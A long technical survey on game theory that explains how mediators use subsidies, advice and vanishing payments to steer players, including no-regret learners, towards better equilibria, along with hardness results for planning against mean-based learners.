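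Paying the company to install chargers first would cost 20. It needs 10 to install them while everyone drives a petrol car, and another 10 to keep them in the next round, when it is still responding to those petrol cars. Paying five drivers 1 each to choose electric cars first is cheaper. The company can then serve five cars with either pumps or chargers, so it is willing to install chargers. The five drivers need another 1 each in the round when it does so, because they are still responding to the pumps. After that, all ten drivers prefer electric cars, and the total cost is 10.

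Huang and colleagues prove that the cheapest path costs exactly twice as much as it would if the two sides took turns. They also show that some cheapest path has at most 2m − 1 rounds, because the mediator can cut out any detour that brings the row player back to an earlier strategy.

### Why the cheapest path is hard to find

Deciding whether the minimum cost is zero is NP-complete. The proof uses the exact cover problem, which is to decide whether some of the triples on a given list together contain every number from 1 to 3s exactly once.

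Take the numbers 1 to 6 and the triples {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {1,4,5}. The first two triples are an exact cover. The corresponding game has two column players, because a cover needs two triples. Each can choose "start", one of the three triples, or "finish". The row player can choose "start", one of the six numbers, or "finish". Everyone begins at "start", and the mediator wants everyone at "finish". The payoffs that matter are as follows:

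- Until the row player is at "finish", a column player earns 1 from "start" or any triple and 0 from "finish". After that, only "finish" earns 1.
- If the row player chooses a number, it earns 1 for each column player whose triple contains that number.
- If the row player chooses "finish", it loses 2 for each column player at "start" and earns ½ for each one at a triple.

The column players can move from "start" to any triples without a subsidy, but they won't go to "finish" before the row player does. The row player won't go to "finish" without a subsidy while either column player is still at "start". So the cost depends on what the row player prefers once both column players have chosen triples.

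| Row player's strategy | Payoff against {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} | Payoff against {1,2,3} and {1,4,5} |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Number 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Number 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Number 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Finish | 1 | 1 |

Against the two disjoint triples, no strategy earns more than "finish", so the row player moves there without a subsidy and the column players follow. Against the overlapping pair, number 1 earns 2, so the mediator has to pay the row player 1 to move to "finish". It has to pay 1 again to keep the row player there while the column players follow, so the whole path costs 2.

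With s column players, "finish" still earns 1 in total when all of them are at triples. It is a best response only if no two of the chosen triples share a number, in which case the s triples contain all 3s numbers. A free path therefore exists exactly when the list has an exact cover. The question is in NP because 2m − 1 rounds are always enough and a computer can quickly check a proposed path of that length.

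Every move on a free path is a best response, so this result also concerns reachability. The mediator pays nothing and only tells indifferent players which best response to choose, but working out what to tell them is NP-hard.

The result also rules out approximation within any fixed factor unless P = NP. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 1,000 of the minimum would have to find a free path whenever one exists, because 1,000 times zero is zero. The problem remains hard without exact ties. If the column players slightly preferred "start" to the triples, the cheapest path would cost a tiny amount with an exact cover and at least 2 without one, so the algorithm would still have to distinguish the two cases.

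### Easier cases

The mediator can always find the cheapest path by treating each profile as a point on a map and the cost of each move as a distance. This takes polynomial time if the number of column players is fixed, because there are m · nᵏ profiles. It also takes polynomial time if the number of their strategies is fixed, because the mediator only has to track how many column players choose each one. For the company and the ten drivers, this reduces 2,048 profiles to 22 combinations of the company's strategy and the number of drivers choosing each of theirs.

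Deciding whether a transition costs at most a given amount is NP-complete even when the row player has only two strategies. Each strategy the mediator could request from a column player has a price and makes the row player more or less willing to move. Finding the cheapest combination resembles the knapsack problem of packing valuable items under a weight limit.

Huang and colleagues also solve a case with single-peaked payoffs, which fall with distance from a best point. A service provider and its customers choose places along a line. The provider wants to minimise its total distance to the customers, so its best place is that of the median customer. Each customer wants to be near the provider. In the cheapest plan for moving the provider from one place to another, the customers below the median stay where the provider was, and those above it all go to the same place. The mediator can therefore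 find the cheapest plan by trying every pair of choices for that place and the median customer's.

For the general problem, they give a polynomial-time algorithm with an additive error. For each pair of row strategies, it solves linear programs that allow fractions of column players, and then rounds to whole players. A shortest-path search joins the resulting steps. The cost exceeds the minimum by at most

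2m(2‖R‖ + ‖C‖),

where ‖R‖ and ‖C‖ are the sums of all the entries in the two payoff tables. In the car example this is 2 · 2 · (4 + 6) = 40, which is useless for ten drivers, since the cheapest path costs 10. With a million drivers the cheapest path costs a million, and the error is still at most 40. In the exact cover example the bound is in the hundreds, so it can't distinguish a cost of 0 from a cost of 2.

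The model leaves out much of what makes real transitions difficult. All the column players are identical, and none of them cares what the others do. Drivers who influence one another, or who differ in how much they dislike electric cars, would need a different analysis.

### Paying the ten agents once

The ten agents do respond to one another, but they are interchangeable, which makes the calculation easy. Suppose they switch one at a time, and the mediator pays each agent once, as it switches, for what it loses at that moment. The first agent gives up 0.65, the second 0.55, and so on down to 0.05 for the seventh:

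0.65 + 0.55 + 0.45 + 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 2.45.

The remaining three gain by switching, so they follow without payment. The total subsidy equals the potential barrier that random errors have to cross. The agents earn 2.5 more per round in all-cautious than in all-fast, so the gain from one round exceeds the whole subsidy.

This calculation assumes that paid agents do not reconsider before the others have switched. When only three agents are cautious, the first to switch earns 0.3 and could earn 0.75 by switching back. If all the agents can reconsider every round, the mediator has to keep paying everyone who has already switched. If it adds one agent per round, it would pay m agents 0.75 − m/10 each in round m, for a total of 7 over the first seven rounds.

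Contracts are another way to deal with this problem. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, studies offers to agents whose payoffs form a weighted potential game, a slight generalisation of a potential game. The scheme ranks the agents and makes each an offer that is dominant to accept, given that those ranked earlier accept theirs. For the ten agents, this could mean offering the first slightly over 0.65 for being cautious, which is enough whatever the others do, then offering the second slightly over 0.55, which is enough given that the first will accept, and so on. All ten can decide at once, so nobody has to bear a loss while waiting for others, but each must be confident that those ranked earlier will accept. Chan proves that the scheme is optimal under any assumption about equilibrium selection that is more pessimistic than expecting the equilibrium with the highest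 potential.

Subsidies can also stay in place and change which outcomes are equilibria. According to *Subsidy design for better social outcomes* (2024), computing the best total subsidy of this kind is NP-hard in games with n agents. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) studies a separate problem, in which the mediator pays learners and knows nothing about them except that their regret is low.

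### Choosing whom to move

An outsider may care more about how many players it has to influence than about how much it pays them. *Optimal targeting in super-modular games* (Como, Durand and Fagnani, 2020) studies how to find the smallest group that an outsider must force to adopt and keep playing a new action so that best responses can lead everyone else to adopt it. In these games each player has two actions, and the new one never becomes less attractive when more of the others adopt it. For the ten agents, any group of seven is a smallest such group.

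In general, finding the smallest group is NP-complete, but checking a given group is easy. We let any willing player adopt the new action and repeat this until nobody else wants to, and the order doesn't affect the final outcome. *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (2022) proves that after an outsider offers incentives to a population at equilibrium, the population likewise reaches the same new equilibrium whatever order the agents move in, provided that every agent keeps getting turns.

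Building up a group by repeatedly adding the player with the largest visible effect can fail, because adding a player may have no visible effect until the group is nearly complete. For example, the first six agents forced to be cautious persuade nobody else. The algorithm of Como and colleagues therefore starts with the group of all players and moves at random among groups that are large enough to succeed, favouring the smallest ones.

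### Advice that only some players follow

A planner without money can announce a better outcome and hope that enough players try it. Balcan, Blum and Mansour introduced a model of this in *Improved Equilibria via Public Service Advertising* (2009) and extended it in *Circumventing the Price of Anarchy* (2013). It has four steps:

1. The planner recommends an action to each player.
2. Each player independently follows the advice with probability α.
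3. While the followers stick to the advice, the other players settle into an equilibrium among themselves, possibly the worst one available.
4. The followers return to pursuing their own interests, and everyone makes best responses until play reaches an equilibrium.

The advice works best in cost-sharing games, where players choose routes through a network and split the cost of each link with its other users. Suppose a hundred commuters can each drive at a cost of 1 or share a bus that costs 10 in total. If everyone drives, nobody wants to take the bus alone. But if each commuter has a 20% chance of following advice to take the bus, about twenty do so, and a driver who joined them would pay less than 0.5. The remaining drivers switch, and everyone then pays 0.1 and has no reason to leave. The advice can fail only if fewer than ten people follow it, which has a probability of about 0.2%.

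Balcan and colleagues prove that, for every cost-sharing game and every α above zero, the expected cost of the final equilibrium is at most proportional to (log n)/α times the lowest possible cost. By comparison, the worst equilibrium can cost n times the lowest possible cost. In the proof, the planner advertises the cheapest outcome. About a fraction α of each link's intended users follow the advice, so anyone else can use the link for roughly 1/α times their intended share of its cost. This limits the total cost after step 3. The later best responses only lower the potential, so they can raise the cost by at most a factor of about log n.

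Without advice, the commuters may take an extremely long time to end up sharing the bus. Balcan and colleagues consider a version in which each player has many cars to choose from, the bus costs about log n, and players start at random and move one at a time. Players can use any learning rule that never makes an action more likely than one that has been better in every state so far, such as best response or the logit rule. The average time before enough players take the bus together grows faster than any polynomial in n.

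Other games have a threshold for α. In a consensus game, each player chooses one of two colours and loses 1 point for each neighbour with the other colour. If α is above ½ and everyone has enough neighbours, advertising one colour almost certainly leads everyone to adopt it. For 1,000 players and α = 0.6, the theorem requires each player to have about 690 neighbours. If α is below ½, some networks return to a very bad equilibrium, such as one where two large groups with few links between them have different colours. Players who ignore the advice keep the old colour because most of their neighbours do, and the followers later change back.

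The ten agents also have a threshold, since at least seven must follow the advice to be cautious. If each does so with probability 0.5, the chance that at least seven do is about 17%, and with probability 0.8 it is about 88%. The mediator in the earlier calculation could choose which agents to pay and stop at seven, but the advertiser has to rely on enough agents responding at the same time.

Advice can work better when players keep choosing whether to follow it. In another version of the model, players on their turn pick at random between the advice and a best response, and commit to one only after a long trial period. Consensus games then reach the best outcome with high probability on any network if α is above ½, even if players have few neighbours, whereas in the original version a small isolated group with no followers would never change. A follow-up paper, *Near Optimality in Covering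 and Packing Games by Exposing Global Information* (2011), shows that advertising also helps in covering games, which can model decisions such as which sensors in a network should stay awake.

Advice is much less effective in scheduling games. Suppose there are many pairs like the two jobs described earlier, stuck on each other's machines, where each takes 100 minutes instead of 1. If every job outside one pair follows the advice to move to its own machine, that pair still won't move, because neither job gains by switching alone. Balcan and colleagues show that the final outcome can be arbitrarily worse than the best one even if all but two jobs follow the advice and the planner chooses which two are left out. With as many machines as jobs, a planner using advice alone must persuade every job but one to get any guarantee.

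## Paying no-regret learners to reach a chosen equilibrium

The subsidies in the last section rely on knowing how the players move, for example that each of them best-responds to the previous round. A mediator dealing with learning agents may know much less. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, which Brian Hu Zhang, Gabriele Farina and colleagues released in 2023 and revised in March 2026, assumes only that every player's regret tends to zero, at a rate the mediator knows. The players repeat a game for T rounds. In each round the mediator sets nonnegative payments that depend on what the players do, and these payments count towards the players' regret. The steering problem is to meet two goals as T grows:

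- The average payment per round tends to zero.
- The players' observed behaviour becomes indistinguishable from a given target equilibrium.

Without the first goal the problem would be trivial, because the mediator could simply pay everyone enough to do as it wished.

### Promises that cost nothing to keep

The solution builds on k-implementation. In *K-Implementation* (2011, first version 2003), Monderer and Tennenholtz consider an outsider who cannot change the rules, forbid actions or fine anyone, but can promise payments that depend on the outcome. They assume only that players avoid dominated actions. A k-implementation of an outcome is a set of promises that makes all actions dominated except those that produce the outcome, and that costs at most k when the players choose those actions.

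Suppose two agents each choose between two service providers. The fast provider is worth 6 to an agent that has it to itself, the slow one is worth 4, and sharing either of them halves its value. The outsider wants agent 1 to choose the fast provider and agent 2 the slow one. It promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 now does better with the fast provider whether agent 2 chooses fast (13 against 4) or slow (6 against 2). Agent 2 does better with the slow provider whether agent 1 chooses fast (4 against 3) or slow (12 against 6). The agents therefore choose different providers, and the outsider pays nothing because neither condition for payment is met.

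In general, the cheapest implementation of a pure profile z costs

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₐ [uᵢ(a, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(z)],

which is the sum of what each player could gain by leaving z alone. This is zero exactly when z is an equilibrium. For the ten agents, all-cautious therefore costs nothing to implement. A profile with nine cautious agents and one fast one costs 0.25 every time, because the fast agent would gain that much by switching. Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025), in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, found the same divide among no-regret learners in a two-player investment game. When the target is not an equilibrium, payments that vanish on average can fail, and the mediator has to keep paying.

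### Making caution the better choice

To steer the ten agents to all-cautious, the mediator can pay each cautious agent

α + max(0, 0.75 − m/10),

where m is the number of cautious agents and α is a small bonus. The second term makes up the difference whenever caution earns less than speed. A cautious agent then receives at least 0.75 + α in total, and a fast agent still earns 0.75, so caution is better by at least α whatever the others do. Once all ten comply, the compensation disappears and each agent costs the mediator only α.

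The bonus is necessary. Without it, an agent at all-fast would earn 0.75 from either action, so it could stay there forever without regret.

Suppose each agent's total regret over T rounds is at most √T. Every round in which an agent is fast costs it at least α compared with being cautious, so

α × (number of fast rounds) ≤ √T.

With α = T^(−1/4), each agent is fast in at most T^(3/4) rounds.

| Rounds | Bonus α | Most rounds in which an agent is fast | Most an agent can collect in bonuses |
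|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.1 | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 |
| 10⁸ | 0.01 | 1 million (1%) | 1 million |
| 10¹² | 0.001 | 1 billion (0.1%) | 1 billion |

A larger bonus would bring the agents into line sooner but cost more. This choice of α balances the two.

Over 10⁸ rounds, all ten agents are cautious together at least 90% of the time. The mediator owes compensation only when three or more are fast, and never more than 0.25 for each fast agent, so compensation averages at most 0.025 a round. With bonuses included, the mediator pays the whole group at most 0.125 a round, a twentieth of the 2.5 a round that the agents gain from the change. Still, the total can reach 12.5 million, far more than the 2.45 for the one-off transition in the last section, because the mediator knows so little about how the agents learn.

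The general mechanism works for any pure equilibrium of a game in which everyone moves once, at the same time, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If everyone follows the target, each player is paid α. If anyone deviates, each player who still follows the target is paid 1 + α. The average payment and the gap from the target both shrink at the rate T^(−1/4).

### Limits on payments alone

No fixed total budget B is enough for every horizon. The proof uses a game with two coordination equilibria and learners who keep their regret below 2√T but nearly always play the equilibrium the mediator doesn't want. After the first B² rounds, they play it whenever it is still an equilibrium under the current payments. If the payments would give a player a reason to deviate from it, the learners instead choose a profile at which the mediator has to pay more than ½, which can happen at most 2B times before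 the budget runs out. With a budget of 100, the learners avoid the unwanted equilibrium in at most 10,200 rounds, however long they play.

Such learners are contrived. Ordinary learners that had settled at all-cautious would probably stay there after the payments stopped, since each would lose by leaving, but low regret alone doesn't guarantee that they will.

Some mixed equilibria also cannot be reached without advice. Suppose two players earn 1 each if their actions match and −1 each otherwise, and a third player, who has no choice to make, loses 10 if the first two match. In the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, the first two each toss a coin to choose their action. But if the game with payments has a pure equilibrium, learners can play it and have no regret. To stop the first two from matching, the mediator has to keep making substantial payments.

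A mediator that can give advice avoids this problem by tossing the coins itself and privately telling each player what to do. Following the advice is then a definite strategy in a larger game, so the mediator can reward it as before. The same method steers players to any correlated equilibrium.

### Sequential games

In a game played move by move, a strategy is a plan for every situation that might arise. If the mediator sees the players' complete plans, it can compensate each player as though everyone else had followed the target, and the rate T^(−1/4) still holds. More realistically, the mediator sees only the moves the players make. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* proves that in this case, for any constant cap on the payment per round, there is a game in which steering fails.

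In that game, n hunters each choose between stag and hare without knowing whether they are hunting alone. There are n + 1 equally likely hunts, one for each hunter alone and one for the whole group. A lone hunter earns ½ for hare and nothing for stag. In a group hunt, the hunters choose one after another, starting with a random member. If all choose stag, each earns 1. As soon as one chooses hare, the hunt ends and nobody earns anything. Everyone choosing stag and everyone choosing hare are both equilibria, but hunters earn twice as much on average in the first.

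To move a hunter away from hare, the mediator has to reward stag. If it rewards lone hunters for choosing stag, it must keep paying them after everyone has switched, so the payments never vanish. It can otherwise reward stag only when the first hunter in a group hunt chooses stag and the next one chooses hare. This is n times rarer than hunting alone, so the reward has to be at least n/2 to outweigh the ½ that the hunter gives up by choosing stag when alone. With forty hunters the reward would have to be at least 20, and the proof shows that a cap of 10 is too low.

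Steering becomes possible again if the cap on payments can grow with the horizon T. The mediator pays every player a bonus α when all the observed moves follow the target. If any player's observed moves deviate, the mediator instead pays a large reward P to each player whose moves follow the target. The bonus shrinks as T^(−1/8) and the reward grows as T^(1/8).

The paper also covers a mediator that computes the best equilibrium while steering towards it. The table gives the rates for learners whose total regret grows as √T and omits constants that depend on the game.

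| What the mediator sees | Target | Average payment | Gap from the target | Both at T = 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in a one-move game, or complete plans | Given | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) | 0.01 and 0.01 |
| Only the actual moves of a sequential game | Given | T^(−1/8) | T^(−1/4) | 0.1 and 0.01 |
| Actions in a one-move game, or complete plans | Computed while steering | T^(−1/6) | T^(−1/6) | 0.05 and 0.05 |

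The omitted constants can be so large that, in a sequential game with 1,000 possible endings, the theorem for the middle row requires at least about 7 × 10¹⁶ rounds.

### Experiments

The method works much faster in simulations than the theory guarantees. The researchers tested the mechanism for sequential games on four small games:

- a three-player version of Kuhn poker
- a game in which a smuggler may bribe a sheriff
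- a version of Battleship in which losing a ship costs more than sinking one earns
- a game in which two drivers compete for passengers

They computed the best equilibrium in advance and used CFR+, a regret-minimising algorithm developed for poker, for every player. They kept the reward P constant, adjusted the bonus according to how far play was from the target, and made no payments in the first ten rounds. In most cases a reward of at most 8 was enough to bring the learners to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds. Larger rewards brought them there faster but cost more.

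They also ran a two-player stag hunt with multiplicative weights. Without payments, the learners reached the worse equilibrium from three of the four starting points shown. With vanishing payments, they reached the better one.

### When the mediator does not know the payoffs

So far the mediator has known everyone's payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removed this assumption for games in which everyone moves at once. The mediator starts out knowing only which actions each agent has.

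No-regret learners respond to their whole history, and an agent that has done much better than any fixed action would have can behave arbitrarily for a long time without breaking its regret bound. The mediator therefore can't just raise the payment for an action until the agent takes it. Instead, it lowers the payment for the agent's current action and raises the payments for the agent's other actions. In effect the two play a zero-sum game, and the average payments settle where the agent is indifferent. If nine agents are fast, the tenth loses 0.65 by being cautious, so the average payment for caution ends up 0.65 higher than the average payment for speed.

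When there are several agents, the mediator studies one at a time. It signals an action to each of the others and pays them well to take it, then repeats this for every combination of their actions. The number of rounds is polynomial in the number of action profiles (combinations of all the agents' actions), and every method needs a number of rounds at least roughly proportional to the number of profiles. A hundred agents with two actions each have about 10³⁰ profiles, so the method is impractical for large groups unless the mediator knows something about the structure of the agents' payoffs.

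After learning the payoffs, the mediator chooses a target that maximises its own benefit minus what it pays. It may keep paying for an outcome that isn't an equilibrium if the outcome is worth the price. Its average result approaches the best possible at the rate T^(−1/4). Zhang and colleagues also prove that, against some no-regret learners, no mediator can do better in the long run, even one that knows all the payoffs.

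*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extended this to sequential games where the mediator sees only how each round turned out. This method does search for the payment at which an agent switches. To find the tenth agent's loss of 0.65, the mediator might first offer payments of 0.25 and 0.75 for caution. The agent mostly stays fast at the lower payment and mostly turns cautious at the higher one, so its loss lies roughly between them. A test may give no clear answer if the payment is close to the true loss, but at least one of the two tests always gives a clear answer. The mediator gives each test a new label. Yorulmaz and Başar assume that the agent treats each label as a separate learning problem, so its earlier history doesn't affect the result.

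The mediator uses about T^(3/4) rounds for such tests and steers in the rest, refining its recommendations as its estimates improve. Average payments shrink as T^(−1/8), while the gap between actual and recommended play and the shortfall from the mediator's best equilibrium shrink as T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. This answers a question that the original steering paper left open. The method requires the stronger assumption about labels. It also requires a table of complete strategy profiles, and this table can be exponentially larger than the game tree.

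Yorulmaz and Başar tested the method on a stag hunt and on two-player Kuhn poker. In the stag hunt, the recommendations were close to random at first, and the learners soon followed them. The recommendations then moved gradually towards both players choosing stag. In poker, the payments and both gaps fluctuated at first and then fell during the 50,000 rounds of steering.

Listing every profile is infeasible for very large populations. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) studies agents that respond to the overall distribution of behaviour rather than to particular individuals. A mediator can steer such a population to a target without knowing its payoffs in advance, at an average cost that approaches the cost of keeping it there. However, the agents must have low regret over every stretch of rounds, not just over the whole run.

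### How this fits with the hardness theorems

Finding the best equilibrium is often NP-hard, and there is probably no learning rule that has steps that can be computed efficiently and reaches an equilibrium quickly in every game. Steering is consistent with both results.

In the basic problem, the mediator is given a target. Finding one can still be hard. In sequential games, the mediator can compute the best advice in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, but only because it sees everything that happens, including the players' private information. In succinct games, finding the best correlated equilibrium remains NP-hard. The problem is also hard if the mediator would accept any of several outcomes and wants the cheapest. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether promises costing at most k can confine two players to a given set of outcomes.

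Payments also change the game the agents are learning. Equilibria are hard to find when each player's best action depends on everyone else's. With payments, caution is best in the ten-agent game whatever the others do, so each agent can discover this by trying both protocols. The mediator uses its knowledge of the payoffs to coordinate the agents through these payments. If it has to learn the payoffs first, the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of players, as in Hart and Mansour's bounds on uncoupled learning.

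### Whether real agents would respond

Payments influence only agents that keep learning and whose objective includes the payments. Paying the owner of a deployed language model with fixed weights will not make the model more cautious unless the owner retrains it or changes its instructions. The experiments above used regret-minimising algorithms, so they are not evidence about language models. Other learning rules need a separate analysis. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) considers agents whose next policy depends only on their current policy and rewards. The mediator doesn't know the update rule and has to learn it while steering, without a chance to start again.

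The ten-agent mechanism still works if some agents ignore the payments. If two of them stay fast, the other eight still become cautious, and the mediator pays them only their bonuses. If four stay fast, the mediator must also pay each of the other six 0.15 per round for as long as it wants them to stay cautious.

Agents that learn more slowly cost more to steer. If total regret grows as T^(3/4) instead of √T, the best balance over 10⁸ rounds is a bonus of 0.1, at which each agent may be fast 10% of the time.

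Collusion is a more serious problem for the general mechanism, which pays 1 + α to everyone who complies when somebody does not. With α = 0.01, the ten agents could take turns being fast. In each round, the nine cautious agents would earn 1.91 each and the fast one 0.75, an average of about 1.79. If all complied, they would earn only 1.01 each. Each agent would regret its own fast rounds, so the theorem rules this behaviour out, but agents that could agree on it would be better off. The mechanism designed for the ten agents doesn't have this weakness, because it never pays a cautious agent more than the bonus plus what that agent loses by not being fast.

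### Observation and funding

The mediator also has to see what the agents do. If a fast agent can pass as cautious, it collects the bonus and any compensation on top of its usual 0.75. Payments of any size can fail when players have private information. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, a player should choose one action after one private signal and a different action after another, but the outsider making the payments sees only the action. To make the player obey after the first signal, the outsider would have to pay at least 7 more for the first action than for the second. After the second signal, it would have to pay at least 1 less for the first action than for the second, so no payments can do both.

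Players must also believe that the outsider will pay, including in situations it hopes will never arise. At α = 0.01, the ten-agent mechanism could cost up to 1.44 in a single round, and the general mechanism up to about 9. In sequential games the largest promised payment grows with the horizon, so players may not believe an outsider with limited funds, even if it expects to pay very little.

The players themselves could fund the payments. Over 10⁸ rounds, the owner of one of the ten agents could keep that agent cautious and pay the other nine at a cost of at most about 0.11 a round, while its own agent would earn about 0.24 more than at all-fast. But every owner would prefer someone else to pay. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) studies players who let their learning agents pay one another, and calls a game stable if no player gains by starting to pay when nobody else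 does.

A player might also promise payments to change what the others do, then withdraw the promise and change its own strategy. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) prevents this with a mediator that makes legally binding offers. A player who joins must make the agreed payments and follow the recommended strategy. These payments fund the subsidies, so no outside money is needed.

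## Steering a learner by playing against it

A player who can't pay the others may still influence what they learn by how it plays. In the earlier two-agent game, a fast agent earns 3, and a cautious agent earns 4 if the other is cautious and nothing otherwise. Suppose both agents have been fast for 100 rounds, and agent 2 always chooses the action that would have earned it the most so far, a rule called fictitious play. Speed would have earned it 300 in total, and caution 0. If agent 1 now becomes cautious, caution gains 1 on speed in each round, so agent 2 switches after about 300 rounds. Agent 1 earns nothing during those rounds, giving up the 900 it would have earned by staying fast. It then earns 4 a round instead of 3, so it breaks even after another 900 rounds.

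Researchers call agent 1 the optimiser and agent 2 the learner. The optimiser knows both players' payoffs and the learner's update rule, and it plans its actions over T rounds to maximise its total reward.

### Learners that follow cumulative payoffs

Let S(b) be the total payoff that action b would have earned the learner so far. Under multiplicative weights, the learner plays b with probability

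exp(η · S(b)) / Σ exp(η · S(b′)),

where the sum runs over all its actions b′ and η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, an action that is 50 points behind another is about 150 times less likely.

Fictitious play and multiplicative weights are both mean-based. A learner is mean-based if it assigns probability at most γ to any action that is more than γT points behind another, where γ tends to zero as T grows.

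*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows how an optimiser can exploit such learners. The table gives a version of the paper's game, with the optimiser's payoff first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but a learner that expects Bottom more than half the time prefers Middle. The usual benchmark, the Stackelberg value, is 0 in this game. It is the most the optimiser could earn per round by committing to one mixed strategy and letting the learner best-respond.

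Over 1,000 rounds against fictitious play, the optimiser can earn about 900 by playing Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. While the optimiser plays Top, the learner plays Left and the optimiser earns nothing, but Middle's score falls to −500. After the switch to Bottom, Left loses its lead within about 50 rounds, but Middle's score takes all 500 to return to zero. For the roughly 450 rounds in between, the learner plays Right and the optimiser earns 2 a round.

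The learner has no regret, because it earns about 0 in total and no single action played throughout would have earned more. But it would have gained about 450 by playing Middle whenever it played Right. Some learners pass a stricter test, which compares their earnings with what they could have earned by replacing each action with another every time they played it. Deng and colleagues proved that no optimiser can average more than the Stackelberg value against these learners in the long run. Under mild assumptions, an optimiser can get arbitrarily close to that value against any no-regret learner and can compute the right commitment in polynomial time. Planning is therefore hard only against learners from which an optimiser may be able to earn more than the Stackelberg value.

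### Three hardness results

Deng and colleagues described the planning problem geometrically. The learner's scores are the coordinates of a point, and each action of the optimiser moves the point in a certain direction. They left open how to find the best route. Later papers proved that no polynomial-time method works in every game unless P = NP:

- Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, considered fictitious play. They started from the problem of finding a tour that visits every node of a network exactly once. In their game the optimiser can earn T if such a tour exists and at most T − 1 otherwise. This left open whether an optimiser could efficiently come close to the best reward, and fictitious play is not a no-regret rule.
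- Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, closed both gaps by proving that planning against multiplicative weights is hard even if the optimiser accepts a small fixed loss per round. They used a travelling salesman problem with distances of 1 and 2, where even getting within about 0.2% of the shortest tour is NP-hard.
- Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extended this to every fixed deterministic mean-based learner whose γ shrinks fast enough. The optimiser may also mix its actions in every round.

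In the 2026 theorem, the optimiser's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and R* is the reward of the best sequence of pure actions. For some constant c > 0, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a total reward of at least

R* − cT,

up to terms that grow more slowly than T, unless P = NP. The loss therefore grows linearly with the length of the game. Being allowed to mix doesn't help the optimiser, even though the theorem compares it only with pure sequences.

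### Turning an independent set into reward

The proof starts from the independent set problem, which asks for a large set of nodes in a network, no two of them linked. The nodes come in groups of a fixed size r, and all nodes in a group are linked to each other, so an independent set contains at most one node per group. It is NP-hard to tell whether some independent set has a node from every group or no independent set has nodes from more than 1/128 of the groups, even when one of the two is known to hold.

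In the corresponding game, the optimiser has a setup action, plus an activation action and a harvesting action for each node. The learner has a neutral action that always earns 0, a rewarding action for each node, and an alarm action for each node and each link. The optimiser earns 1 if it harvests a node while the learner plays that node's rewarding action, and 0 otherwise, so it must first make the rewarding action attractive to the learner.

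The learner's scores depend only on how often the optimiser has used each action. If s is the number of setup rounds divided by the number of nodes, the scores are:

- **Rewarding action of node v:** activations of v − harvests of v − s
- **Alarm of node v:** activations of v − 1.5s
- **Alarm of the link between u and v:** activations of u + activations of v − 1.5s

Suppose three nodes form a line, with node 2 linked to nodes 1 and 3. The table shows the learner's scores as the optimiser prepares and harvests node 1, and then under each of two ways to continue.

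| Optimiser's actions | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Alarm 1–2 | Alarm 2–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup for 300 rounds | −100 | −100 | −100 | −150 | −150 |
| Activate node 1 for 150 rounds | 50 | −100 | −100 | 0 | −150 |
| Harvest node 1 for 50 rounds | 0 | −100 | −100 | 0 | −150 |
| Next, activate node 3 for 150 rounds | 0 | −100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Or activate node 2 for 150 rounds | 0 | 50 | −100 | 150 | 0 |

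Harvesting node 1 earns the optimiser nearly 50, because the learner plays its rewarding action until the score is almost back to 0. Node 3 has no link to node 1, so the optimiser can earn nearly 50 from it the same way. But if the optimiser activates node 2 instead, the alarm for the link between nodes 1 and 2 reaches 150. The learner then plays the alarm, and harvesting node 2 earns almost nothing. Activating node 2 for longer doesn't help, because this raises the alarm just as fast.

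The alarms for single nodes limit how much the optimiser can gain from each node. If it activated node 1 for 1,000 rounds, the rewarding action's total would reach 900, but the total for node 1's alarm would reach 850. The optimiser could then harvest only about 50 times before the alarm overtook the rewarding action.

A large independent set therefore gives a large reward. The harder step is to show that any sequence with a large reward reveals a large independent set. The optimiser could, for example, return to the setup action until s reaches 400. If it then activated node 2 for 450 rounds, node 2 could yield a reward of nearly 50 as well. To handle this, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis divide the sequence into stages, during each of which s grows by a factor of less than 1.5. A node can yield a substantial reward only if it has been activated at least about s times and each of its neighbours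 at most about s/2 times. These counts never decrease, so two linked nodes can't both meet these conditions within one stage. This means the nodes that yield substantial rewards in a stage form an independent set.

Let q be the size of the largest set found this way and N the number of nodes. The total reward is at most about 6qT/N, while an independent set of size q lets the optimiser earn at least about qT/(6N). These bounds differ by a factor of 36, which is less than the factor of 128 between the two kinds of network, so one could tell from a nearly optimal plan which kind it came from. The argument uses only the total weight on each action, so it applies equally whether the optimiser activates a node once or with probability ½ in each of two rounds.

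### Why zero-sum games are easier

In a zero-sum game, the optimiser doesn't need to plan ahead. A best response to the learner's current mixed strategy always earns at least the game's value v. The learner's regret bound means no plan can earn more than Tv plus that bound over T rounds. Best-responding in every round therefore comes within that bound of the optimum, even if the optimal plan uses mixed actions.

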